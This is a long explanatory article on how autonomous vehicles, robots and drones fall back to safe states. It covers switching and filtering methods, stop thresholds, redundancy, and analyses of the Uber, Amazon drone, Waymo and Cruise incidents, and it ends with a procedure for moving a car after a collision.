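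The switch therefore depends on an accurate model of what the simple controller can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the same limitation in checks that look one control period ahead. These checks take little computation, but their guarantees depend on how accurately the designer knows the region from which the simple controller can recover. If the designer assumes ice all year round, the car will be safe but will often switch to the simple controller unnecessarily.

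The robot also needs a rule for switching back. If the complex controller resumes as soon as the robot is back inside the safe region, it may immediately steer the robot out again, and repeated switching could make the robot unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* therefore requires the simple controller to stay in control for a minimum time so that the robot can settle.

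A gentler alternative is to correct the complex controller's commands without replacing it. Engineers call one way of doing this a backup control barrier function. At each moment, the software simulates the backup manoeuvre and records the smallest safety margin, h, that the robot would have along the way. In the simplest version, the robot may carry out any command that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

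where a is a constant that the designer chooses. With a at 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by up to 5 metres per second, but a margin of 1 metre may shrink by only half a metre per second. The software then picks the permitted command closest to what the complex controller wanted. The robot slows its approach to the danger and may never need the backup manoeuvre itself.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared this method with two that switch from the ordinary controller to a backup. Model predictive shielding lets the ordinary controller continue for one more step only if the backup would still work afterwards. The other method, gatekeeper, looks further ahead and finds the longest time the ordinary controller could continue before switching to a backup that would still work.

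In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The only shelter was a pocket in the side wall. With a backup control barrier function or model predictive shielding, the robot stayed safe but kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then completed the trip. In a simulated motorway test, the ordinary controller ran 100% of the time with gatekeeper, 67.5% with shielding and 60.8% with the barrier function. Shielding and the barrier function also each caused an unnecessary lane change.

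Gatekeeper's advantage comes with a risk. It can accept a state in which the backup would fail now but would work a few seconds later, provided the ordinary controller keeps driving until then. If that controller crashes first, the robot has no safe fallback. Gatekeeper is therefore better suited to catching bad decisions than to handling hardware faults. A designer who needs protection from both should also require the backup to work immediately, though this will make the robot more hesitant.

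*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) addresses hesitancy differently, by enlarging the known safe region while the robot is running.

### How long the final state stays safe

All of these methods need somewhere for the emergency path to end. Kim and colleagues assume a known final region where the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Zheng and colleagues define fail-safe driving as reaching and staying in a minimal risk condition, which they say is usually a passively safe stop. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* treats a stop anywhere inside the permitted driving area as generally safe.

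On an open road, this assumption is often false. Tandon and colleagues note that the usual approach relies on the surroundings adapting to a stopped vehicle. A car that waited in a lane of an English motorway for two hours, about as long as the taxi in Wuhan, would have a 2.4% chance of being hit at the illustrative rate used earlier. A proof that covers the car only until it stops there omits most of the danger.

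*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* goes further and argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. Such a manoeuvre might end somewhere safe, but only by chance, as any other movement might.

Some final states involve motion. In *SanDRA*, a car on a motorway can end its emergency path by following the vehicle ahead under a cruise controller proved safe. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), which plans flights for groups of aircraft, requires a backup trajectory that continues indefinitely. Such states avoid the dangers of stopping in traffic, but a robot can maintain them only while its equipment works and its energy lasts.

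A more realistic approach would be to give each final state a time limit. Stopping in a live lane might count as safe for two minutes, on a hard shoulder for an hour, and in a parking space for a day. A plan that ends in the lane would then need a next step, such as closing the lane or moving the car. The limits would be rough estimates, but usually better than assuming the car can stay where it is indefinitely.

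Designers can also exclude places where no stop is acceptable, such as level crossings, from the final region. The planner will then keep the car off a crossing until there is room on the far side. If the crossing is 10 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, immediate braking anywhere in a 15-metre stretch of the approach and crossing would leave part of the car on the tracks. The car spends 1.5 seconds in that stretch at 10 metres per second and 7.5 seconds at 2 metres per second.

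During those seconds, the car can only get out by driving forwards. Software can make sure that the space ahead is clear, but it can't move a car that has lost power.

### Equipment for a fallback that keeps moving

After a fault, a car needs far more working equipment to leave a crossing or reach a hard shoulder than to stop in a straight line.

| Function | Enough for a straight stop | Needed to reach a refuge | What could disable both copies |
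|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy for one brake application | A second supply that can run everything below for the whole manoeuvre | A short circuit that drains both supplies |
| Braking | One preset application | A second brake system that can vary its force | A leak in shared pipework |
| Steering | None | A second steering motor, or brakes that can turn the car by slowing one side | A jammed steering rack |
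| Computing | A simple circuit that triggers the brakes | A second computer that already holds the current emergency path | The same software error |
| Sensing | None | Separate sensors facing forwards and towards the refuge | Fog, mud or a shared data cable |
| Propulsion | None | Enough speed to roll clear, or a motor that still runs | A fault that locks the wheels |

If the computers, sensors, steering and brakes together draw 2 kilowatts, three minutes of driving takes 100 watt-hours, which a small battery can supply. It is harder to make sure that whatever disables the main supply doesn't also disable the battery.

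If two power supplies each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, the chance that the second fails during a three-minute drive to a refuge, after the first has failed, is about one in 200,000. If one failure in a hundred affects both supplies, that chance is at least one in a hundred, about 2,000 times as high. Separate wiring and fuses may therefore improve safety more than a third battery would.

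Separating the computers means using different software as well as different hardware, since two copies of the same program can produce the same error at once. A Simplex design already has a second, simpler program, but this gives little protection against hardware faults if both programs run on one computer. The second computer also needs a fresh copy of the emergency path in every planning cycle, because Pek and Althoff's rule of continuing with the last verified plan cannot be followed if the only copy was on the computer that failed.

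That copy lets a car make a short stop with almost no view of its surroundings. The emergency path already allows for every legal movement of other road users, so the car only has to track its own position. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that Jonasson and colleagues tested in 2020 using only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. Over the 28 metres a car needs to stop gently from 15 metres per second, a one-degree heading error would put it half a metre off course, so it would probably stay within an ordinary lane. Over 800 metres to an emergency area, the same error would put it 14 metres off course, so a drive of that length needs working sensors that can detect the road.

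Some manufacturers already fit part of this equipment. Zheng and colleagues give the example of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which has redundant braking and steering so that the car remains controllable if a component fails. They add that redundancy is expensive and heavy, and that the logic for handing control from one system to another can also fail. For example, if two computers give conflicting results about whether the brakes work, a third can break the tie, but it can also fail.

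A cheaper option is to make better use of whatever still works. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) presents a controller for a car whose power steering has failed, and tests it among a line of vehicles using adaptive cruise control. The system detects a fault, locates it, and estimates its type and size. The controller uses that estimate to plan a route to a safe state with the steering that remains.

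This depends on a correct diagnosis, because if the software overestimates how well the car can still steer, it may start a lane change that the car cannot finish. A second steering motor can take over without such a precise estimate, which is a good reason to pay for one on a car that will often drive where stopping in the lane is dangerous.

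## Setting the trigger for a stop

Backup steering and power let a car carry out a fallback, but its software must first determine that one is needed. In the comparison between stopping in the lane and driving to a refuge, the car had already diagnosed its fault, but often the evidence is ambiguous. A dark patch ahead may be a person or a shadow, and an odd reading may come from a failing sensor or a splash of mud. A robot that stops for every possible problem will make many false stops, where there was no danger that required stopping, while one that waits for conclusive evidence will have missed stops, where it carries on although stopping would have done less harm.

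### How likely the danger has to be

Suppose that a stop causes harm s whether or not there is a danger, and that continuing into a real danger causes harm d. If p is the probability that the danger is real (the letters have new meanings here), the expected harms are

harm of stopping = s

harm of continuing = p × d

Stopping does less harm when p × d is greater than s, so the robot should stop when

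p > s ÷ d

If a stop does no harm, which is nearly true for a fenced factory arm, the threshold is zero and any suspicion of danger is enough to justify stopping. If d is 100 and a stop does 1 unit of harm, the robot should stop when the probability of danger is above 1%. If a stop does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20%.

The difference matters most when the evidence of danger is weak. Suppose a robot detects 1,000 possible dangers, each with a 5% chance of being real, and continuing into a real danger causes 100 units of harm. Continuing every time causes 5,000 units of harm, from the 50 dangers that were real. If each stop causes 20 units, stopping every time causes 20,000, so the robot should continue. If each stop causes 1 unit, stopping every time causes only 1,000, so the robot should stop.

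The formula holds only if a stop prevents all the harm, which a late stop may not do. If a stop prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes s ÷ (e × d). With s at 20 and d at 100, a stop that prevents half the harm is worth making only when the probability of danger is above 40%. A stop that prevents less than a fifth of the harm isn't worth making even when the danger is certain.

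The formula also assumes that continuing is harmless when there is no danger, that the robot can only stop or carry on, and that the software's probabilities are accurate. When the software estimates a 20% chance of danger, there should be danger about one time in five. Engineers can check this against recorded drives, although dangerous moments may be too rare for a precise check.

The harm from an unnecessary stop and the harm from a missed one also vary from place to place. The same weak evidence of a hazard might justify a stop on an empty side street but not on a motorway with a lorry close behind. A single threshold for every road is easier to test, but it will be too high in some places and too low in others.

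### Uber's suppressed braking

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how far Uber had gone to avoid false stops.

Uber's software held off braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or building up the braking faster than a set limit. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator in the driver's seat could take over. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

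If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision afterwards, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane.

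The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for a second. It alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing only the one-second delay would probably have changed little. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking then, increasing its braking as fast as Uber's limit allowed, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. Full braking at 7 m/s² from the same point would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, which most pedestrians survive.

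The car had a much better chance of stopping in time 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away and ordinary braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in 67 metres. By then the software had been detecting an object for more than a second and a half, but it predicted that the object would stay in the next lane.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its weak oversight of operators. In effect, Uber had set a very high threshold for hard braking and relied on a person to catch whatever the software missed. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, without fully replacing them.

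After the crash, Uber re-enabled the Volvo systems, let its own software brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and had it keep an object's movement history when the object's classification changed.

### False automatic braking today

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because real dangers are so rare that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 100,000 contains a real danger, and a detector recognises 99% of dangers but also reacts to one harmless scene in a thousand. In 100,000 scenes, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. Only about 1% of its alarms are therefore real, which is borderline for justifying a stop with a harm rating of 1 and far too low for one with a rating of 20.

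Recent evidence from ordinary vehicles is mixed. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation into unexpected braking that covered about 695,000 Teslas, and found little demonstrated risk. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA had received around 300 complaints when it opened the case in 2022. After software updates, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed.

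The Teslas were braking under cruise control and driver assistance, not automatic emergency braking, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). They typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph and never stopped completely. Complaints rose after Tesla removed radar and relied on cameras alone in 2021, which might suggest that the radar had been preventing false alarms. But complaints also rose after a recall over phantom braking that year, and publicity alone can increase complaints.

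Harder braking is more worrying. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025) describes 475 reports of false emergency braking in Hondas, three involving a crash and two an alleged injury. Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system's limits.

Trucks have a worse record. NHTSA's investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks had collected 24 reports involving a crash, 13 involving an alleged injury and one involving a death, according to the trucking magazine Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. In November 2026, Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks because their software could lose a radar setting. The radar then behaved as if it were further left than it was, so the truck could brake for slow or stationary objects in the next lane.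 Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the defect and knew of no injuries.

That month NHTSA also gave large carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its stricter emergency-braking rule. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* quotes the agency's head as saying the technology already "prevents countless crashes" but has not advanced as much as expected. Truck drivers had complained that guardrails on bends and the shadows of overpasses triggered braking.

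Like San Francisco's incident counts, these complaints do not give a rate, but they suggest that designers should treat a brief loss of speed differently from a full stop. Some of the Freightliner trucks stopped completely in a travel lane, where a false alarm is far more dangerous than one that slows a car by 10 mph.

### Two drones that cut their motors in flight

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone was coming in to land at the company's test range in Oregon when it cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, traces both crashes to faulty readings from the drones' lidar, which estimates height above the ground. Because of these readings, the software registered that the drones had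 landed.

Bloomberg reported, based on NTSB documents, that a software update had made the lidar more prone to error in rain. But the board's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. RecallCheck's copy of the board's record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, lists the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The evidence for the software change is therefore much stronger than the evidence for rain.

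Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that push in when the drone touches the ground. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. If so, a lidar fault alone could not have stopped an MK27's motors in the air, because at least one switch would also have had to indicate a landing.

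Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, and that the company had found ways to replicate the switches. The objection is partly fair, since switches can fail too and the description of the vote comes from one unnamed person. But Amazon has since combined several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident, which is the same principle as the vote.

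The MK30 also had a much better fallback than dropping. FLYING describes a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone switches to vertical flight, scans for a clear spot and lands there. This did not help in Oregon, because the software had not detected any problem. The software was carrying out the normal shutdown at the end of a flight, so a designer who analysed only emergency stops would have overlooked the command that destroyed both drones.

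### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo had nearly the opposite problem in 2026, when its cars repeatedly drove into areas they should have stayed out of. It had begun driverless passenger service on US freeways the previous November. In April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

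The company's recall filing for 3,871 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the behaviour to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. In the threshold formula, these are different errors that need different repairs. A car that does not recognise the zone underestimates the probability of danger, so it needs better sensors, software or maps. A car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid another hazard weighs the harms wrongly, and better recognition won't fix that.

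Waymo tried to fix both. It decided on the recall in June and updated the whole fleet by the end of the month. The new software was meant to recognise work zones more reliably, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered a work zone. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and announced at the end of July that passenger service would return, starting in Phoenix, as Barmann reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

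On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A car that gets past may be driving at speed on a road that workers believe is empty.

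California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had made its corrections (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

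On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. The filing covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Waymo said that none caused a collision or injury and that it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In early December, FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* still mentioned the withdrawal from freeways and did not mention a return.

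The June software left a serious problem unsolved, since there were still eleven incidents in the autumn, after thirteen in the spring. It is unclear whether the software reduced the rate, because Waymo had expanded its freeway service in between.

The incidents also show how quickly the right threshold can change. In an open freeway lane, stopping is dangerous because of the traffic behind. Once a car is inside a closed lane, little traffic can hit it and there may be workers ahead. Stopping is now less dangerous and continuing more so, so a much weaker suspicion should be enough to trigger a stop. Software that keeps the open-lane threshold in the closed lane will continue when it should stop.

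### Independent sensors and voting

Moving the threshold alone reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence can reduce both. The table below uses the detector from the earlier example, which misses 1% of dangers and reacts to 0.1% of harmless scenes. It assumes that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Share of dangers missed | False alarms per 100,000 harmless scenes |
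|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 100 |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 200 |
| Both of two sensors | 2% | 0.1 |
| Two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.3 |

The right rule depends on whether a missed danger or a false stop does more harm. Any one sensor should be able to stop the machine when stopping does little harm, as with the fenced arm, but the sensors should have to agree when a false stop could be disastrous, as with a drone's motors. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree reduces both errors but adds the weight, price and maintenance of a third sensor. If one scene in 100,000 contains a danger, this rule raises the chance that an alarm is real from about 1% to about 77%, well above the 20% needed for the more harmful stop.

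As with backup power supplies, a shared cause can undo most of this benefit. Suppose one false alarm in ten has a cause, such as heavy spray, that affects all three sensors. The vote would then let through about 10 false alarms per 100,000 scenes instead of 0.3, and an alarm would be real only about 9% of the time. In Oregon, a second lidar running the same faulty update might well have given the same false reading that the Amazon drones had landed. A switch under the body works in a different way.

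Even different sensors can share a weakness in what they measure. The MK27's two switches might both stay extended after a landing on soft ground, and the vote would then keep the motors running. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does when the vote does not confirm a necessary shutdown.

### Slowing before stopping

A robot that can slow down as well as stop needs two thresholds. Suppose again that a full stop does 20 units of harm and a real danger does 100 if the robot carries on. Slowing does 2 units of harm and halves the harm from a real danger. Slowing is then better than carrying on when the probability of danger is above 4%, and a full stop is better than slowing when it is above 36%. The robot therefore reacts at much lower probabilities of danger than it would with the single 20% threshold, but makes fewer full stops.

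Slowing also gives the sensors more time, as it did for the car that spent 20 seconds examining its own fault. It could have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software had several seconds of conflicting evidence without starting to slow in response. But a car that slows for every uncertain object at the roadside will irritate its passengers and may surprise the driver behind.

The car also needs a rule for what to do if the doubt remains. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This avoids the difficult judgement, but the service also loses those roads on many occasions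 when they turn out to be dry.

One option is to tie the car's response to its distance from the water. The car can keep slowing so that it can always stop before the edge, and enter only if it gets positive evidence that the water is shallow. Without that evidence, it stops at the edge or, if it can, turns off earlier. The drawback is that more cars will wait at puddles.

The software also has to keep a record of why it slowed or stopped. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to, but something then hid the officer from view and a collision followed. The Straits Times reports that Waymo completed a software update on 6 November to improve how its cars respond to people directing traffic. A signal to stop should stay in force until the officer cancels it or there is other good evidence that it has ended, and losing sight of the officer is not good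 evidence. Uber's software had a related weakness when it discarded the pedestrian's movement history. However, if the software keeps a signal in force for too long, the car may go on waiting for an officer who has left.

### Checking whether a shutdown makes sense

For some commands, the robot can check whether the action is plausible in its current state. Suppose cutting a drone's motors in the air would do 1,000 times as much harm as leaving them running for a moment after landing. The software should then cut them only if the probability that the drone has landed is above 99.9%, a level of confidence that a single lidar reading rarely justifies.

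Simple physics can rule out many errors. A drone that was 66 metres up one second ago could have fallen only about 5 metres since, so a reading that puts it on the ground must be wrong. This check catches a sudden jump but not a gradual downward drift. To detect drift, the drone needs another measure of height, such as air pressure.

The drone can also test whether it has landed, at little risk, by reducing its thrust slightly before it cuts the motors. If it is still in the air, it will start to sink, its motion sensors will register the movement, and the software can restore the thrust. The test keeps the propellers turning for perhaps a second or two longer after every real landing. A driverless car could similarly keep its steering and computers running while its wheels are turning.

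Any such check can also block a shutdown that people need. If a drone has crashed but its height sensor still reads 10 metres, the software may keep the propellers spinning near whoever comes to help. The designer should make an exception for a drone lying on its side, and give people on the ground a way to cut the power themselves.

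## Deciding whether to move after a collision

A driverless car that has hit something and stopped can stay where it is or clear the lane. Clearing the lane ranks higher on the list of fallbacks because a car stopped in traffic endangers other people. But someone may be under the car, and moving it could then do far more harm than blocking the road.

### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Koopman used this investigation and a law firm's report to reconstruct what happened, measuring time from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

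| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi's front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a standstill |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 s | The software registers a fault and starts to slow the car |
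| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman wrote that this undoubtedly made her injuries much worse.

Exponent concluded that the car may have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian. But Exponent calculated that braking when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would just have prevented contact. The car began braking about half a second after she landed. Koopman also criticised the car for speeding up by 8 mph a few seconds earlier, while she was crossing its lane. It sped up because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

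### Why the car moved again

The software had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. After that, the software repeatedly lost and regained track of her, and it last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the second impact. Koopman argued that the software should not have "forgotten" someone who had just been hit a few feet away.

According to Exponent, the car's mistake about the pedestrian's position affected what it did after the collision. Just before impact, the lidars could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the car's body helped to hide the rest of her. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the rule for this side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane. Exponent said that losing the label "pedestrian"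 did not affect the car's response, because Cruise's collision software treated anything smaller than a vehicle as a possible person.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software tried to move the car to a place it had already reached. A correct map might have kept the car still, but only by luck, because the software would still not have detected the woman underneath.

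The car's left-side wide-angle camera could have shown where the woman was, because her feet and lower legs stayed in view throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

The most serious fault was the rule that let the car move without human approval. Better sensors and maps would make the other errors rarer but would not eliminate them. The car set off again after a twentieth of a second, even though its software had registered a possible collision with a person.

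The car stopped when it did because of a fault response designed for a different problem. The woman's body held one wheel back, so the wheels turned by different amounts, and the software treated the difference as a fault. Without that response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The response still came two seconds after the wheel spin, and the car took another three seconds to stop. After a collision, the first unexpected wheel spin should trigger a hard stop. Ice might cause some false stops, but they would do little harm to a car that is barely moving.

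Cruise redacted much of Exponent's analysis of the car's behaviour after the impact, so outsiders cannot check whether other rules contributed.

### The recall

Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software in its *Equipment Recall Report*, filed on 2 November 2023. The report describes the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed still, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise wrote that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. NHTSA's summary of the recall adds that moving after a crash can cause another crash.

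Cruise described the result of the change but not the new rule, so an assessor can't tell whether the updated car would stay still after a slightly different crash, such as one where a cyclist falls under it from the side.

The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash came after a little over five million miles of driving. The chance of at least one such crash in the first five million miles would be about 39% if the true rate were one in 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were one in 100 million. The more pessimistic estimate seems more plausible, although a single crash is weak evidence. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would cover 10 million miles in ten days, so even a rare error of this kind needs a planned response.

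Cruise also failed to tell reporters about the dragging. Smith concluded in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that this omission had at some point become intentional.

### The case for waiting

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after it detects a collision, even if the public is pressing companies to keep roads clear. He adds that it should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, is unambiguous.

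A short wait would probably have prevented the dragging. Remote staff connected within five seconds, and one later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on. A driverless car has no driver to get out and look underneath, so it has to rely on its cameras and on people elsewhere.

Koopman suspects that earlier complaints about Cruise cars blocking streets encouraged the company to make its cars clear the lane quickly. Those complaints were justified, but they were about much longer blockages than a 30-second check after a collision would cause.

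The remote staff's performance is a better reason for caution. They called the crash a "minor collision", and Koopman found no sign that they phoned the emergency services, which learned of it from a bystander. People who misjudge a crash this badly could also approve a harmful movement. Remote staff should therefore have to watch the recording of the impact and establish where the person is now before they can let the car continue.

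### Fast roads, fires and lost connections

On a fast road, even a short wait can be dangerous. In the illustrative figures for an English motorway, each minute stopped in a live lane causes 15 deaths and serious injuries per 100,000 stops, so a 30-second wait would cause 7.5. Suppose that driving off with somebody under the car always causes one death or serious injury, and that waiting always reveals the person. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that somebody is there is above about one in 13,000.

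After a collision with a pedestrian or an unidentified object, the chance is far higher than that. If the car has hit only another vehicle, the chance may be lower, and waiting may be more dangerous than an ordinary stop because the crash could have left the car sideways or without lights. If waiting is ten times as dangerous, the threshold rises to about one in 1,300. A motorcyclist or a driver who has got out could still be lying beside the car, so the software has to check. But Koopman's recommendation is too broad for a car that has only clipped another car's mirror, has kept track of everyone nearby and can still steer. That car should drive to a refuge without waiting for a person.

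A fire leaves less time to act, but moving the car is rarely the best response. Moving doesn't get the passengers away from the fire, and they can get out safely only while the car is stopped. The software should unlock the doors and alert the fire service immediately, without waiting for remote staff.

If the fire is in a vehicle alongside, moving a few metres might save a passenger who can't get out. Suppose the fire has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the passenger during a 30-second wait, and there is a 1% chance that somebody is under the car. The car should move at once. If the car has just lost track of a pedestrian it hit, the chance that somebody is underneath might be 50%, and it should stay still while people try to free the passenger.

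A lost data link is harder to plan for, because the car may wait indefinitely. The collision may break the antenna, or the car may be somewhere without a signal. In San Francisco, emergency crews reached the scene about eight minutes after the crash. An eight-minute wait in the motorway lane would cause 120 deaths and serious injuries per 100,000 stops, so staying is better if the chance that somebody is under the car is above about 0.12%. If the crash makes waiting ten times as dangerous, the threshold rises to 1.2%. When a car has hit a pedestrian and lost track of them, the chance is almost certainly above both thresholds, so the car should stay even if nobody answers.

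### A procedure for moving again

The car should stop after every collision. Before it moves again, the software, with help from remote staff where necessary, has to establish:

1. What the car hit. Anything unidentified counts as a person.
2. Where everyone who was close to the car before the impact is now. If somebody has disappeared, the software assumes they are under the car.
3. Whether the space under and right beside the car is clear, using cameras or other sensors that cover it.
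4. Whether the steering and brakes still work.
5. Whether the car has a safer place to go, and isn't already there.

The second check would have kept the Cruise car still even though the software had misclassified the impact. The check should cover only people within a few metres, because pedestrians on a busy street constantly disappear behind vans and into shops.

| Situation | Who may authorise movement | How long to wait | If nobody answers |
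|---|---|---|---|
| The car may have hit a person, or somebody nearby has disappeared | Remote staff who have located the person, or emergency crews at the scene | As long as necessary | Stay, turn on the hazard lights and keep trying to reach the emergency services |
| The car hit only a vehicle, on a city street | Remote staff | Up to two minutes | Pull over if the car passes all five checks; otherwise stay |
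| The car hit only a vehicle, on a fast road | The car's software, if the car passes all five checks | No wait if it passes; otherwise ask remote staff | Stay until somebody can complete the checks |
| A fire or similar danger threatens people who cannot get out | The car's software, if staying is more dangerous than moving | No wait | Act on the same comparison |

The two-minute limit is a rough guess, and an operator should replace it with one based on how long its own staff take to assess a crash. The two-minute limit is suitable only for streets where traffic is slow enough for other drivers to stop in time.

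Once somebody has authorised the movement, the car should start at about 1 metre per second and stop at the first unexpected resistance. Braking at 3 m/s², it would stop in about 17 centimetres, compared with about 2 metres from the 7.7 mph that the Cruise car reached.

### What operators do now

Waymo followed a similar sequence in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The girl had minor injuries. This case was easier than the one in San Francisco because she had stood up and walked to the sidewalk (Waymo, *A commitment to transparency and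 road safety*, 2026).

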